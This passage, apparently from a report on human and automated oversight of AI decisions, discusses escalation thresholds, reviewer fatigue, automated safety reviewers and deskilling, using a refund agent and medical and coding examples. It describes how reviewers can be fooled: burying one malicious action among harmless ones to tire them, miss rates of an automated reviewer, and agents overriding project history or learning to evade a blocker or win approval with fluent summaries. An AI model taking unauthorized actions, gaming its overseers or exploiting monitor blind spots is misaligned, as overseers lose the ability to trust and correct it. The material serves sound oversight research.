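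To move to the next stage, Nolla needs written approval from the state and must meet safety targets, including 95 percent agreement with physicians and no serious adverse events. A hundred patients are too few to test either target well. If physicians would disagree with the AI in 7 percent of cases over the long run, it would still have a 29 percent chance of reaching at least 95 percent agreement on its first 100. The adverse events in the first stage also come only from prescriptions that two physicians had approved, so a lack of serious events would be partly due to the physicians' review. The second stage is the first test of what happens to patients when the AI prescribes alone.

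The agreement figure also depends on how the company counts. In the first five months of the Doctronic pilot, according to Fierce Healthcare, the first physician agreed with 91 percent of the AI's renewals. A second physician reviewed the cases where the first asked for more information, and at least one of the two found the renewal appropriate in 97 percent of all cases. By Nolla's 95 percent standard, the AI would fail on the first count and pass on the second. The second review could only raise the figure, because it left out the renewals that the first physician had approved. The physicians worked for Doctronic, although the state has started an independent review.

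A count of disagreements gives a slightly wrong dose the same weight as a dangerous drug. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, a status page from about three months into the pilot, adds a grade for medical risk. The disagreements Doctronic had reported ranged from "no risk" to "minor-to-moderate risk". Grading makes the 95 percent target easier to interpret, because five disagreements in 100 would be acceptable if they were trivial but not if they were serious.

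Fadul told KSL that Nolla had already tested the AI on more than 10,000 cases. If no errors were found in any of them, the upper limit on the error rate would be 0.03 percent, far lower than the pilot itself could establish. That limit would hold only if someone had checked every case properly and the test cases resembled the patients who sign up in Utah.

For mild acne, the staged design seems reasonable. Errors that are common enough to matter will probably show up within the first few hundred patients, and most should do little harm. The checks would probably miss a rare but serious error. If 1 prescription in 10,000 were dangerous, all 1,400 checks in the table would have only a 13 percent chance of including one. Patients' main protection against such errors is that the AI may prescribe only topical treatments, and anything else goes to a clinician.

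## Sending only selected decisions to a person

A random tenth of the day's refunds contains one error on average, so the reviewer spends nearly all of those 50 minutes on correct refunds. *Escalation* uses the time better by passing a decision to a person only when a rule or a model marks it as risky or uncertain. All other decisions take effect without review.

### A score and a threshold

In a typical design, the software scores how risky each refund looks. Refunds above a threshold wait for the reviewer, and the agent pays the others at once. The score can come from fixed rules (such as adding points for a large amount or a third claim in a month), from a model trained on past errors, or from the agent's estimate of how likely it is to be right. The agent's estimate is a poor guide when the agent has misread the order, because the agent will probably still rate the refund as safe.

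Suppose the retailer flags 100 refunds a day, and these contain 8 of the 10 errors. At a detection rate of 0.6, the reviewer catches 8 × 0.6 = 4.8 errors in 50 minutes. The reviewer would catch 0.6 errors in a random sample of the same size, and 6 by checking every refund, which would take more than eight hours. In the formula for errors that get through, c (the share of wrong refunds that reach the reviewer) is now 0.8, so the result is 5.2 errors a day.

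The threshold trades off two errors. A *missed flag* lets the agent pay a wrong refund that nobody has seen, and a *false alarm* sends the reviewer a sound one. In this example there are 2 missed flags and 92 false alarms a day. A lower threshold gives fewer missed flags and more false alarms, as these invented figures show:

| Refunds flagged | Errors among them | Reviewing time | Errors caught at d = 0.6 |
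|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 4 | 10 minutes | 2.4 |
| 100 | 8 | 50 minutes | 4.8 |
| 300 | 9 | 2 hours 30 minutes | 5.4 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 8 hours 20 minutes | 6 |

Going from 100 flagged refunds to all 1,000 takes another seven and a half hours and catches 1.2 more errors.

A reviewer should also be more suspicious of flagged refunds, because 8 in 100 are wrong instead of 1 in 100. With the same costs as before ($40 for a missed error, $10 for a false rejection), a refund is worth rejecting if the evidence against it is about 3 times as likely to come from a wrong refund as from a sound one, instead of 25 times. A reviewer with the sensitivity assumed earlier, using the best threshold for each queue, would catch about 81 percent of the errors among flagged refunds, or 6.5 a day, compared with about half when checking everything. The reviewer would probably catch fewer in practice, because the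 92 sound refunds in the flagged queue look odd and are harder to tell from the wrong ones.

The best escalation threshold depends on the penalty for each error. In *Oversight Has a Capacity*, Turan (2026) worked this out for 125 actions by AI coding agents, such as installing software or deleting files. Asking a person about a safe action carries a penalty of 1 point. Letting an action run carries a penalty of 5 points if it needed approval and 50 if it should never have run. If an action is either safe or in the 50-point group, asking adds 1 point either way, and not asking adds, on average, 50 points times the chance that the action is dangerous. Asking is therefore worthwhile whenever that chance is above 2 percent. With penalties like these and a deliberately difficult set of actions, the policy with the lowest penalty was to escalate almost everything.

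People also have to agree on what counts as risky. Turan had a language model play three kinds of reviewer and label the 125 actions. The "pragmatic" reviewer called 87 of them safe, and the "cautious" one called 45 safe. These reviewers were simulated, but two managers at the retailer could easily disagree as much about whether a $60 refund with a blurry photo is risky.

### Learning to defer

A risk score leaves out whether the reviewer would do any better than the agent. In *learning to defer*, a model learns when to decide by itself and when to hand the decision to a person. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026) credits the approach to Madras and colleagues in 2018 and Mozannar and Sontag in 2020. In its simplest form, the system defers when

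**chance that the person is wrong + cost of asking < chance that the AI is wrong**

where the cost of asking is a fraction of the cost of a mistake. Suppose that fraction is 0.05. With a blurry photo, the agent might have a 30 percent chance of being wrong and the reviewer 35 percent. The agent should then decide alone, even though it is unsure. With a kettle from a batch that the warehouse has warned about, the agent might have a 10 percent chance of being wrong, and a reviewer who has read the warning 2 percent. Since 0.02 + 0.05 is less than 0.10, the system should ask.

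The system can also choose whom to ask. *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (2026) describes an image recognition experiment with three simulated experts, built from real people's answers. Each knew about only four of the ten kinds of object, and the system learned to send images to suitable experts. A retailer could similarly send photos of damaged goods to someone who knows the products and suspicious card payments to its fraud team.

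A company can use this approach with a model it can't retrain, because some methods learn only the deferral rule and leave the model as it is. The company also needs data on when the reviewer is wrong, which is harder to get. The refund records don't show which errors the reviewer missed, so a system trained on them would overestimate the reviewer's accuracy and defer too often. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* considers a further difficulty, in which the system gets human feedback only on the cases it sends to a person, and only after a delay. If the system never sends gift card refunds to a person, it can't learn whether a person would handle them better.

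Many methods treat the person's accuracy and the burden of asking them as fixed, but recent work drops both assumptions. In *To Defer or Not to Defer?*, experts have limited time, so the burden of asking depends on how busy they are. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (2026) deals with experts whose performance changes. For a refund reviewer, the most worrying change is fatigue, which the escalation policy can cause.

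### When escalation tires the reviewer

Turan built a simple model of this, drawing on earlier research on deferring to people who get tired. The reviewer is perfectly reliable up to a certain number of reviews, called the capacity C, and then gets worse with each further review. After ℓ reviews, the chance that the reviewer stops a dangerous action is

**r(ℓ) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, ℓ − C))**

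With a capacity of 50, the reviewer stops every dangerous action up to the fiftieth review, 80 percent at the sixtieth, and 20 percent from the ninetieth onwards.

A dangerous action can now get through because the software didn't escalate it or because a tired reviewer approved it. As the software escalates more actions, the first problem shrinks and the second grows. Turan tried different thresholds to find the escalation rate that let the fewest dangerous actions through:

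| Reviewer's capacity | Best escalation rate | Dangerous actions that pass at that rate | Dangerous actions that pass if everything is escalated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

Escalating everything was worse at every capacity. The earlier calculation, which favored escalating almost everything, assumed a reviewer who never made a mistake.

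This is a simulation on 125 actions with an assumed fatigue curve and no human reviewers. One person judged which actions were dangerous, and put two thirds of them in that category. Turan acknowledges that the result follows from assuming that reviewers get worse as they do more. The simulation shows what fatigue would do if it worked this way, but a company can't use it to work out how many reviews its own staff can handle. It also assumes that a fresh reviewer is perfect, which is generous given that Anthropic's testers refused only about 17 percent of dangerous commands early in a session.

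The effect could be larger in a long queue with few errors. If we apply the same formula to the refund agent, with a capacity of 50 and errors spread evenly through the queue, a reviewer who checks all 1,000 refunds would catch 2.6 of the 10 errors. A reviewer who checks only the 100 flagged refunds would catch 6 of the 8 errors among them. The gap would be smaller if breaks restored the reviewer's attention.

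An attacker could exploit the same weakness by hiding one malicious action among many harmless ones. In Turan's simulation, with a capacity of 25, a policy that escalated 88 percent of routine actions let the malicious action through 40 percent of the time after 50 harmless ones. Under a policy that escalated 26 percent, the reviewer did not tire until the attacker had sent about 100 harmless actions. With enough harmless actions, the attack worked equally well against both policies. A fraudster could try this on the retailer by filing dozens of odd but honest-looking claims before the false one.

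### Sending riskier mammograms to a second radiologist

Breast cancer screening provides better evidence for routing by risk, because researchers have tested it in a large randomized trial. In Sweden, two radiologists normally read every screening mammogram. The Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence trial (MASAI) compared this with a system in which an AI scored each examination from 1 to 10. Two radiologists read the examinations that scored 10, which were 7.2 percent of the total, and one radiologist read nearly all of the rest. Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025), in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer*, report these results:

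| | With AI | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women screened | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Cancers detected | 338 | 262 |
| False positives | 772 | 765 |

With AI, radiologists found 29 percent more cancers per woman screened while doing 44 percent fewer readings, and the false positive rate was about the same.

Some of the extra cancers might never have caused harm, so the trial's main measure was *interval cancers*, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening and before the next one. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, found 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women screened with AI and 1.76 per 1,000 screened without it. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* gives the counts as 82 and 93. The difference could be due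 to chance, but the result ruled out the 20 percent increase that the researchers had set as their limit. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, notes that the trial didn't measure overdiagnosis or deaths from breast cancer, so the effect of AI-supported screening on those is unknown.

The scores separated the examinations well. Lång, Josefsson and colleagues report in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading* that, among the first 80,000 women, radiologists found one cancer in every 14 examinations that scored 10, one in every 212 that scored 8 or 9, and about one in every 5,000 that scored 7 or less.

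The researchers deliberately let radiologists see the scores. They hoped that knowing how common cancer was in each group would make radiologists more suspicious of high-scoring images and less suspicious of low-scoring ones. The refund reviewer should make the same adjustment for a flagged queue. The AI also marked suspicious areas, but radiologists were supposed to read the image before turning on the marks. Although radiologists were told to recall women with the very highest scores unless the finding was obviously false, Hernström and colleagues report that they recalled only 38.9 percent of them.

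MASAI supports a more cautious design than the retailer's. A radiologist still read every mammogram, and a low score only reduced the number of readers from two to one, whereas nobody reviews an unflagged refund. The trial also can't show how much of the benefit came from routing and how much came from the marks. It used one AI system and one brand of mammography machine, and most of its radiologists were experienced.

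A threshold can also look better than it is. Lång and colleagues cite earlier studies in which 87 to 90 percent of the cancers that radiologists found at screening got a score of 10 from the same version of the AI, but only 45 percent of interval cancers did. In *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model*, a newer version of an AI model gave its top score to 93.5 percent of the cancers found at screening, up from 87.1 percent, but still to only about 45 percent of interval cancers. Some interval cancers may not have been visible at the screening. Even so, the retailer could similarly overestimate its risk score by testing it only on errors that its reviewer had caught. Errors that look normal to a reviewer may also get low risk scores, and the retailer would need to check a random sample of unflagged refunds to find them.

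### Automated reviewers

Software can decide cases itself instead of choosing which ones to send to a person. The automated reviewer in Claude Code's auto mode does this. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the March 2026 version.

Many actions never reach the automated reviewer. Auto mode allows the agent to read and search files, and to edit files inside the project, where the user can check the changes later. It also keeps the user's narrow standing rules, but drops broad ones such as permission to run any Python program. Other actions, including most shell commands and web requests, go through two stages:

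1. A fast filter makes a yes-or-no decision, with instructions to block when in doubt.
2. If the filter flags the action, the model looks at it again and reasons through the case before deciding.

Anthropic measured false alarms on 10,000 real actions from its employees' sessions. It measured misses on 52 real "overeager" actions, in which the agent was trying to help but did something dangerous the user hadn't authorized.

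| | False alarms | Misses |
|---|---|---|
| Fast filter alone | 8.5% | 6.6% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% |

The second stage raises the threshold from about −0.1 to 0.8 and sensitivity from 2.9 to 3.6, by the formulas used for the refund reviewer. The system therefore treats fewer actions as dangerous and is also better at telling dangerous actions from safe ones. The miss rate is imprecise because it is based on only 52 cases, and the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 10 to 30 percent. Those cases were all actions that an employee had refused or someone had flagged later, so they leave out any danger that nobody noticed.

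If the fast filter worked equally well on refunds, it would flag about 93 a day, including 9 of the 10 errors. A person who detects 60% of the errors they review would then catch 5 or 6 of those 9. The two automated stages together would catch about 8 and block only 4 sound refunds. Nobody has shown that these rates apply to refunds, but they are a reason a company might prefer to have a model, rather than a person, do the second review.

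The automated reviewer receives the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations. Anthropic removed the explanations so that they couldn't lead the reviewer to a bad decision. In most of the misses the company examined, the reviewer recognized the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, a user might ask the agent to "clean up" a set of proposed code changes, and the agent might overwrite the project's history, which is related to the request but not authorized by it.

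When auto mode blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer way to continue. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in one session, a person takes over. So people mostly see cases where the automated reviewer has already prevented something. If the reviewer wrongly allows an action, the action goes ahead without anyone seeing it. Anthropic accepts that auto mode is arguably a step backwards for someone who reviews every action carefully.

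Later versions of auto mode seem to be better. Anthropic reports that auto mode's miss rate on synthetic attacks by the safety company Apollo Research fell from 12 to 7 percent after Apollo suggested improvements.

Auto mode also did better in the comparison of real sessions described earlier, with serious unintended harm in 2.4 percent of sessions, against 6.3 percent with manual approval. Anthropic found that manual approval did worse at every level of severity it tested.

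Both percentages are hard to interpret because they cover only sessions that a safety system had already flagged. If that system flagged more harmless sessions in auto mode than in manual mode, the share of flagged sessions with serious harm would be lower in auto mode even if serious harm were just as common. The number of harmful sessions per thousand sessions in each mode would be a fairer comparison, but Anthropic doesn't give it.

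### Standing rules

A standing rule can allow a whole class of actions, forbid it, or tell the software to ask each time. The retailer could allow refunds up to $50, ask about larger ones, and never refund more than the customer paid. The last rule would stop the $40 refund for the $25 kettle every time, without involving the reviewer. Rules like this work well when the software can check the relevant fact.

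Many decisions are less clear-cut, and people may not want to settle them in advance. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* reports Ting Yan's August 2026 test of how ordinary users handle such decisions. In the experiment, 113 people who didn't work in software supervised a simulated AI assistant through a day of email, travel and errands. The user's task required 11 of the assistant's 18 actions, such as booking a $35 ride to the airport. The other 7 were overreach, or actions beyond the task, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading the user's private messages.

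Yan compared three designs, each with a different group of users. The first group approved or refused every action. For the second, a model allowed 8 actions and asked the user about the other 10, which included all 7 overreach actions. The third group first set a standing rule for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and accessing private information. Five harmless actions outside these categories ran automatically.

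| | Approve every action | Model chooses what to ask | Standing rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Approval requests per person | 18 | 10 | 10.9 |
| Time spent, including setting rules | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |
| Overreach blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Overreach approved when the user was asked | 40.3% | 46.1% | 66.8% |

Standing rules blocked the least overreach. After adjustments, they blocked 20 percentage points less than requiring approval for every action and 14.5 points less than letting the model choose, although only the first difference remained statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. They also didn't reliably save time.

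Of the 140 rules that users set, 114 were "ask", which left the decision for later, while 16 were "never" and 10 were "allow". As a result, users had to decide on 199 of the group's 245 overreach actions, and they approved 133. Only 15 overreach actions ran automatically because of an "allow" rule.

The rules would have done no harm if this group had refused as often as the people who saw every action. It would then have blocked about 61 percent of the overreach, slightly more than those people did.

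It isn't clear why people in this group approved more. Those who would have refused may have already set "never" rules, leaving more permissive people to answer the requests, but that can't explain the whole difference. Among people who saw every action, 35 percent approved $12 travel insurance that they hadn't asked for. In the standing-rules group, 31 of 35 people chose "ask" for spending, and 61 percent of those 31 approved the insurance. Even if the other four would all have refused, we would expect only about 40 percent of the 31 to approve it. Choosing "ask" may have made people feel they had already been careful, but the experiment didn't test this.

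People also approved the kinds of actions they had earlier said they didn't want. Before the task, Yan asked them how an assistant should handle similar situations. In 56 cases, a person answered "never" but later set an "ask" rule that covered the action. When the assistant asked, people approved 24 of those actions. People in all three groups still reported feeling in control.

The simulation had no real money or private data at stake, which may have made people more willing to approve. Yan also added participants to the standing-rules group after the initial random assignment, though the result was similar among the original participants alone. The four categories were also broad, so one rule about spending couldn't let the assistant pay for a ride but not for a lounge pass. Narrower rules might work better, and Yan suggests the software could propose them. For example, after a user has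 repeatedly approved messages to the same person, it could offer to allow future messages to that person and keep asking about new recipients.

### Why these reviewers caught more than Anthropic's testers

The people who saw every action in Yan's experiment blocked about 60 percent of the overreach, while Anthropic's 1,053 testers caught 13.6 percent of the dangerous commands. Several differences between the two studies could explain this gap.

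The biggest difference is probably how rare the bad actions were. In Yan's experiment, they made up 7 of 18 actions, or 39 percent. Anthropic's testers saw one dangerous command in a session that could include more than 50 requests. In the browser game described earlier, threats were almost as common as in Yan's experiment, and players caught about two thirds of them, close to Yan's result.

Wording probably mattered too, since Yan's participants read plain descriptions such as "Buy a $25 airport lounge pass", while Anthropic's testers had to understand a computer command. How harmful an action sounded also mattered. Of the people who saw every action, 88 percent let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight, which sounds helpful but counted as overreach. Only 21 percent let it post publicly that they were traveling. Excluding the phone call, this group blocked 68 percent of the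 overreach.

Yan's sessions were also short, with 18 requests and about eight seconds for each. But Anthropic's testers caught only about 17 percent of dangerous commands even early in a session, so tiredness can't explain most of the gap. Expectations may explain more of it, since Yan told participants to decide as if they were supervising a new assistant, while Anthropic's testers knew only that they were in a coding study. Neither experiment varied these things one at a time, so we can't tell how much each contributed.

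A refund reviewer who checks everything has a very long queue with one error in 100, much more like the situation of Anthropic's testers. Escalation shortens the queue and makes errors more common in it, which brings the job closer to Yan's experiment. But better flagging doesn't guarantee better decisions. The model in Yan's experiment escalated all of the overreach and only 3 of the 11 required actions, so people could have refused 70 percent of the requests they saw. They still blocked no more overreach than the people who saw all 18 actions. The retailer should therefore use seeded tests to measure the detection rate on flagged refunds, and not assume that a shorter queue has raised it.

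## What the AI and the reviewer learn from approvals

The software can store each proposed refund with the reviewer's answer. After a few weeks, the retailer would have thousands of labeled examples. It could use them to train an automated reviewer that imitates the human one, or to train the agent to make proposals that people accept. The reviewer can learn too, but only if someone tells them how their decisions turned out.

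### A person trains a replacement

*Trial without Error* (Saunders, Sastry and colleagues, 2017) tested the automated reviewer on software that was learning to play Atari video games. The software learned by reinforcement learning, which means trying actions and repeating those that earn a high score. This is a problem in dangerous tasks, because the software has to make a mistake before it can learn to avoid it.

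The researchers picked one "catastrophe" in each of three games. In Pong, the agent must not move its paddle close to the bottom of the screen. In Space Invaders, it must not shoot its own defensive barriers, and in Road Runner, it must not lose a life on the first level. The experiment then had three steps:

1. For about four and a half hours, a person watched every frame of a slowed-down game. When the agent was about to cause a catastrophe, the person blocked the action. The agent received a penalty, and a safe action replaced the one it had chosen.
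2. A classifier called the Blocker learned from this record to predict which actions the person would block. The researchers set its threshold low, so that it would block some safe actions in order to miss as few catastrophes as possible.
3. The person left, the Blocker took over, and the game ran at full speed for another 12 to 24 hours.

Without oversight, the agent caused more than 10,000 catastrophes in each game. With the person and then the Blocker in place, it caused none in Pong or Space Invaders and still learned to play well. In Road Runner, the death rate fell fiftyfold, from 0.005 to 0.0001 per frame.

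Saunders and colleagues also trained an agent that received large penalties for catastrophes but whose actions were never blocked. It never stopped causing catastrophes. In Pong, the cause seems to have been "catastrophic forgetting", in which new training overwrites what an agent learned earlier. Even after an agent had mastered the game, its chance of choosing a forbidden move drifted between one in a billion and 30 percent. A long run without refusals is therefore weak evidence that a company can stop requiring approval, at least if the agent is still training.

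The Pong Blocker also worked on other agents, including one trained to seek out the forbidden zone. But Road Runner was harder, because the agent could earn extra points by dying at the right moment and replaying part of the first level. The Blocker stopped the usual way of doing this. After 16 million frames, the agent found another way, running along the top of the screen to the corner and waiting there for the coyote. Its death rate rose almost to that of an agent without oversight.

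The researchers then checked the 20,000 frames that the Blocker had learned from and found mistakes in the labels. They spent 20 minutes correcting the labels and retrained the Blocker, and the average death rate fell by a factor of 20, from 0.002 to 0.0001. Before the corrections, oversight had cut deaths by a factor of only two and a half.

### Rare errors take longer to learn

How much human time does this kind of training take? If a person needs t seconds to label one observation and labels N of them, the total is t × N. The classifier needs a certain number of examples of catastrophes, written N_cat. If only one observation in ρ is a catastrophe, the person has to label ρ × N_cat observations to collect that many. The human time is therefore

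**C = t × ρ × N_cat**

In Pong, the person took 0.8 seconds per observation, one observation in 166 was a catastrophe, and the Blocker learned from 120 catastrophes. The person's time therefore comes to 0.8 × 166 × 120 seconds, or a little over four hours.

The work went quickly because a new agent makes the mistake constantly. After the agent learned to avoid the bottom of the screen, it tried to go there only about once in 100,000 frames. Collecting the same 120 examples from an agent that good would have taken 0.8 × 100,000 × 120 seconds, or about 110 days of continuous watching. The mistake would have been just as easy to recognize, but the person would have spent nearly all of that time labeling safe frames.

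The refund reviewer needs 30 seconds per refund, and one refund in 100 is wrong. Collecting 120 wrong refunds takes 100 hours, or 12 days. If the agent improves until one refund in 1,000 is wrong, collecting them takes 120 days. Both figures assume that the reviewer recognizes every error. If the reviewer recognizes only 60% of errors, the figures rise to 20 and 200 days. 120 examples would probably be too few, since refunds can go wrong in many more ways than a Pong paddle can.

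Training an automated reviewer to catch errors takes more human time as the errors become rarer. A company that wants to train one should start collecting labels early, while its agent still makes many mistakes.

The method also needs mistakes that a person can see just before they happen. Saunders and colleagues did not count losing a point in Pong as such a mistake, because the decisive error often comes hundreds of frames earlier. A reviewer can see from the proposal that a $40 refund for a $25 kettle is wrong. But if the agent wrongly marks a parcel as lost on Monday and proposes a refund for it on Friday, the proposal will look correct.

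The task must also be slow enough to interrupt, which rules out many physical systems, and the mistakes must appear early. In the game Montezuma's Revenge, an agent of that time might have needed 100 million frames to reach every room with a ledge it could fall off. The researchers estimated that a person would need at least a year to watch that many frames.

### Getting by with fewer human labels

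Making mistakes more common during labeling can save time. In *Look Before You Leap*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2021) sometimes started their agent next to an obstacle and hid the penalty for hitting it so that the agent wouldn't quickly learn to stay away. Three to five hours of labeling were then enough for simple simulated tasks, such as steering a puck around a barrier. Their system also predicted the agent's path several steps ahead and checked it, which nearly eliminated collisions even when the puck needed several steps to brake and checking only the next action came too late.

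Recent work on language-model agents gets many of its labels from software. In *SafetyDrift* (2026), fixed rules labeled 85 percent of 2,947 steps taken by an agent, a language model labeled the rest, and the researchers checked a sample. This method takes little human work, but the labels depend on which tool the agent used and how sensitive the file was, not on the content of the action. Rules like these would give the same label to a $25 refund and a $40 refund for the same kettle.

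*DreamGuard* (2026) keeps people more involved. If a dataset doesn't mark the first harmful step, GPT-5.1 proposes one and two people review it independently. The reviewers start from the model's answer, though, so automation bias could affect these labels too.

Software can also produce the mistakes. *StepSafe* (2026) used AI systems to provoke violations on purpose rather than wait for rare ones to occur. The paper also points out that a label on the outcome doesn't show a model when to intervene. If the retailer learns only that a customer received $15 too much, it doesn't know whether the agent misread the price, misread the policy or picked the wrong order. *StepSafe* therefore marks the steps where intervening would be justified.

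When the AI should ask also depends on the user. *SAFETY SENTRY* (2026) trains a model to execute an action, ask a person or refuse, using labels that account for a short user profile. A cautious user wants to confirm anything irreversible, while a permissive one has already approved routine work.

If people do the labeling, it helps to send them only the most informative cases. *Achieving 10,000x training data reduction with high-fidelity labels* (2025) describes a Google method in which a language model labels a large pool of examples, and experts then label only the confusing ones, where examples with opposite labels overlap. Google reduced its training data by a factor of up to 10,000. But a model can be consistently wrong about a whole group of cases, which then won't look confusing, so the retailer would still need to have people label a random sample of refunds.

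*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) addresses the same problem mathematically. Its agent asks a mentor for help when, among other things, the situation is too different from any in which the mentor chose the action the agent is considering. A refund agent built this way would ask about its first gift card refund, no matter how confident it was. The paper proves a limit on how often the agent is expected to ask, under assumptions about the complexity of the possible policies.

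A system can also learn from other people's decisions. In *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) asked 205 people which personal data an imaginary assistant could share in various scenarios. They trained a model to predict each person's answers from that person's earlier answers and those of similar people. The model was right 66.9 percent of the time with no history from that person, 77.7 percent after one to four scenarios, and 85.1 percent with the full history.

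People allowed 69 percent of the requests in the data, so a model that allowed everything would have been more accurate than the one with no history. Even the best version granted 15.2 percent of the requests that users would have denied. When Wu and colleagues kept only its most confident predictions, accuracy rose to 94.4 percent, but those predictions covered only a quarter of requests, so a person would have to decide the rest.

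### What careless approvals teach

A model that imitates a reviewer also learns to repeat the reviewer's mistakes. On a typical day, 10 of the refund reviewer's 16 refusals are mistakes, so if a retailer used every refusal as an example of a bad refund, most of those examples would be sound refunds.

The damage depends on whether the reviewer's mistakes follow a pattern. Suppose the reviewer refuses 60 percent of refunds with a forgotten sale price and 1 percent of sound refunds. With enough examples, a model can learn that forgotten sale prices are suspicious and block all of those refunds, which would make it better than the reviewer at catching them. If a tired reviewer refuses only 5 percent of them, the signal is much weaker and the model needs far more examples. But if the reviewer never notices refunds going to the wrong card, all of them are labeled as fine, and more labels of the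 same kind won't help the model catch them.

Training the agent on approvals carries a further risk, because it rewards the agent for whatever makes people approve. Mitchell and colleagues describe a possible loop in which tired people approve confident, fluent summaries, training produces more of them, and the summaries make it even easier to approve without thinking. This can happen without any developer intending it. For example, an agent trained only on approvals would learn to write "Item damaged, full refund due", which gets a quick yes, rather than "I found two prices and don't know which applies", which makes the reviewer stop.

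Mitchell and colleagues also worry that an agent could learn which failures people tend to notice and hide the others. They raise this as a possibility and report no experiment that shows it. The Road Runner case gives some support, since the agent found the kind of death that the Blocker failed to recognize. But the agent had millions of frames to search, and the Blocker was a small classifier that never changed.

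According to Mitchell and colleagues, developers should train on approvals only if they check them against an independent measure of oversight quality. The retailer could use only the labels from weeks in which the reviewer caught most of the seeded errors. It could also have a second person recheck the refusals, which takes eight minutes a day. Edits are more useful than refusals for training, because a change from $40 to $25 shows what was wrong. Saunders and colleagues similarly suggested recording why an action was catastrophic, so that a classifier could learn from fewer examples.

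### What the reviewer finds out

The reviewer usually gets worse feedback than the AI. Customers who don't get money they are owed often complain, so the reviewer hears about some of the day's 10 false rejections. Customers who receive too much rarely write in, so the reviewer hears nothing about the 4 missed errors. A reviewer who learned only from complaints would conclude that they were too strict and start approving more.

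In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a short paper about people who supervise automated factories and aircraft, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argues that working knowledge develops only through use and feedback on whether it worked. People who learn it in a classroom, without practice, understand little of it and soon forget it. A training session about sale prices would therefore teach the refund reviewer less than finding out on Wednesday that a refund they approved on Tuesday was $15 too high.

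The retailer can get this feedback from seeded tests, or from a second person who rechecks some of the approved refunds. Engineers often suggested keeping operators alert by making the automatic system fail more often, but Bainbridge thought this a mistake because operators would stop trusting the system. A reviewer who mistakes planted errors for the agent's own may likewise become too suspicious of it, so the software should reveal each planted error right after the reviewer answers, as airport scanners do.

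### When people stop doing the task

Feedback may not be enough if reviewers never do the work themselves. Bainbridge pointed out that skills fade without use, so an experienced operator who has spent months watching a machine may no longer be skilled at running it. Operators also have to take over when something has gone wrong, which requires more skill than usual. The operators of her day had learned by running their plants by hand before automation, and she doubted that later generations would have the same skills.

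The same could happen with refunds. An employee who handled them for years before the agent arrived knows that a "full refund" on a sale item means the sale price. Someone hired to approve the agent's proposals may never learn this.

Bainbridge argued that companies install a computer because it makes better decisions than the operator, then ask the operator to check those decisions. An operator who can't follow the computer's reasoning can judge only whether the result looks acceptable.

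The best-known recent evidence of skill loss comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centers that had introduced an AI tool for spotting growths and used it only on some days. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4 percent of colonoscopies before the tool was introduced, and in 22.4 percent of those they did without AI in the three months after. The drop remained after adjusting for patients' age and sex.

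This study was observational, and other things changed at the same time. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, warned that factors other than AI might explain the result. One possible factor is workload, since the number of colonoscopies rose from 795 before AI was introduced to 1,382 afterward. It rose because Poland had suspended its screening program and the centers took more patients from their waiting lists.

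Another reason for doubt is that colonoscopies *with* AI found adenomas in only 25.3 percent of cases, no higher than the rate for doctors working alone a few months earlier. In randomized trials, similar tools had raised the rate by about 8 percentage points. This suggests that something besides the doctors' unaided skill had changed, such as the patients or the time available.

Three months also seems too short for doctors who average almost 28 years of experience to lose a skill. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that doctors who get used to AI become less motivated and less focused without it. Lower motivation and focus would be bad for patients, but should be easier to reverse than a loss of skill.

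A longer study found no decline. An October 2025 editorial, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, describes the study, in which Okumura and colleagues followed doctors at one center for three years and compared more than 4,700 matched colonoscopies. Doctors who were already good at finding adenomas got better, even without AI. Weaker doctors neither improved nor got worse, and the editorial suggests that they may need structured feedback. The research team included developers of the AI system, so some caution is warranted. Together, the two studies leave it uncertain whether AI assistance erodes doctors' skill.

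### Whether oversight degrades the overseer

Mitchell and colleagues think the problem is general. They argue that oversight requires critical judgment, knowledge of the task and awareness of what the system is doing, and that long use of AI weakens all three.

The argument is plausible, but much of the evidence they cite concerns people who use AI to do a task, such as writing an essay, rather than people who review an AI's decisions all day. Some of it is developers' own accounts of losing concentration. Nobody seems to have followed a group of approvers for a year and measured whether they got worse at catching errors. The retailer could measure this itself by comparing its reviewers' results on seeded tests from one quarter to the next.

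Mitchell and colleagues propose changes to both the software and the workplace. The software could show a reviewer several related actions together, or display the question "What evidence would change your mind?" before a risky approval. It could also flag signs of inattention, such as reviews that get shorter while the approval rate stays the same, or a reviewer who stops opening the order record for large refunds. Mitchell and colleagues admit that this is workplace surveillance, and that managers could misuse the data to judge performance. Reviewers might also learn to open the record without reading it.

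Employers should schedule breaks, move reviewers between tasks, and stop rewarding them for the number of cases they clear. A reviewer who misses planted errors could get a break or retraining. Reviewers should also do the task regularly without AI, much as Bainbridge wanted operators to control the plant by hand for a short period in each shift. The retailer could have its reviewer settle 20 refunds a day without seeing the agent's proposal.

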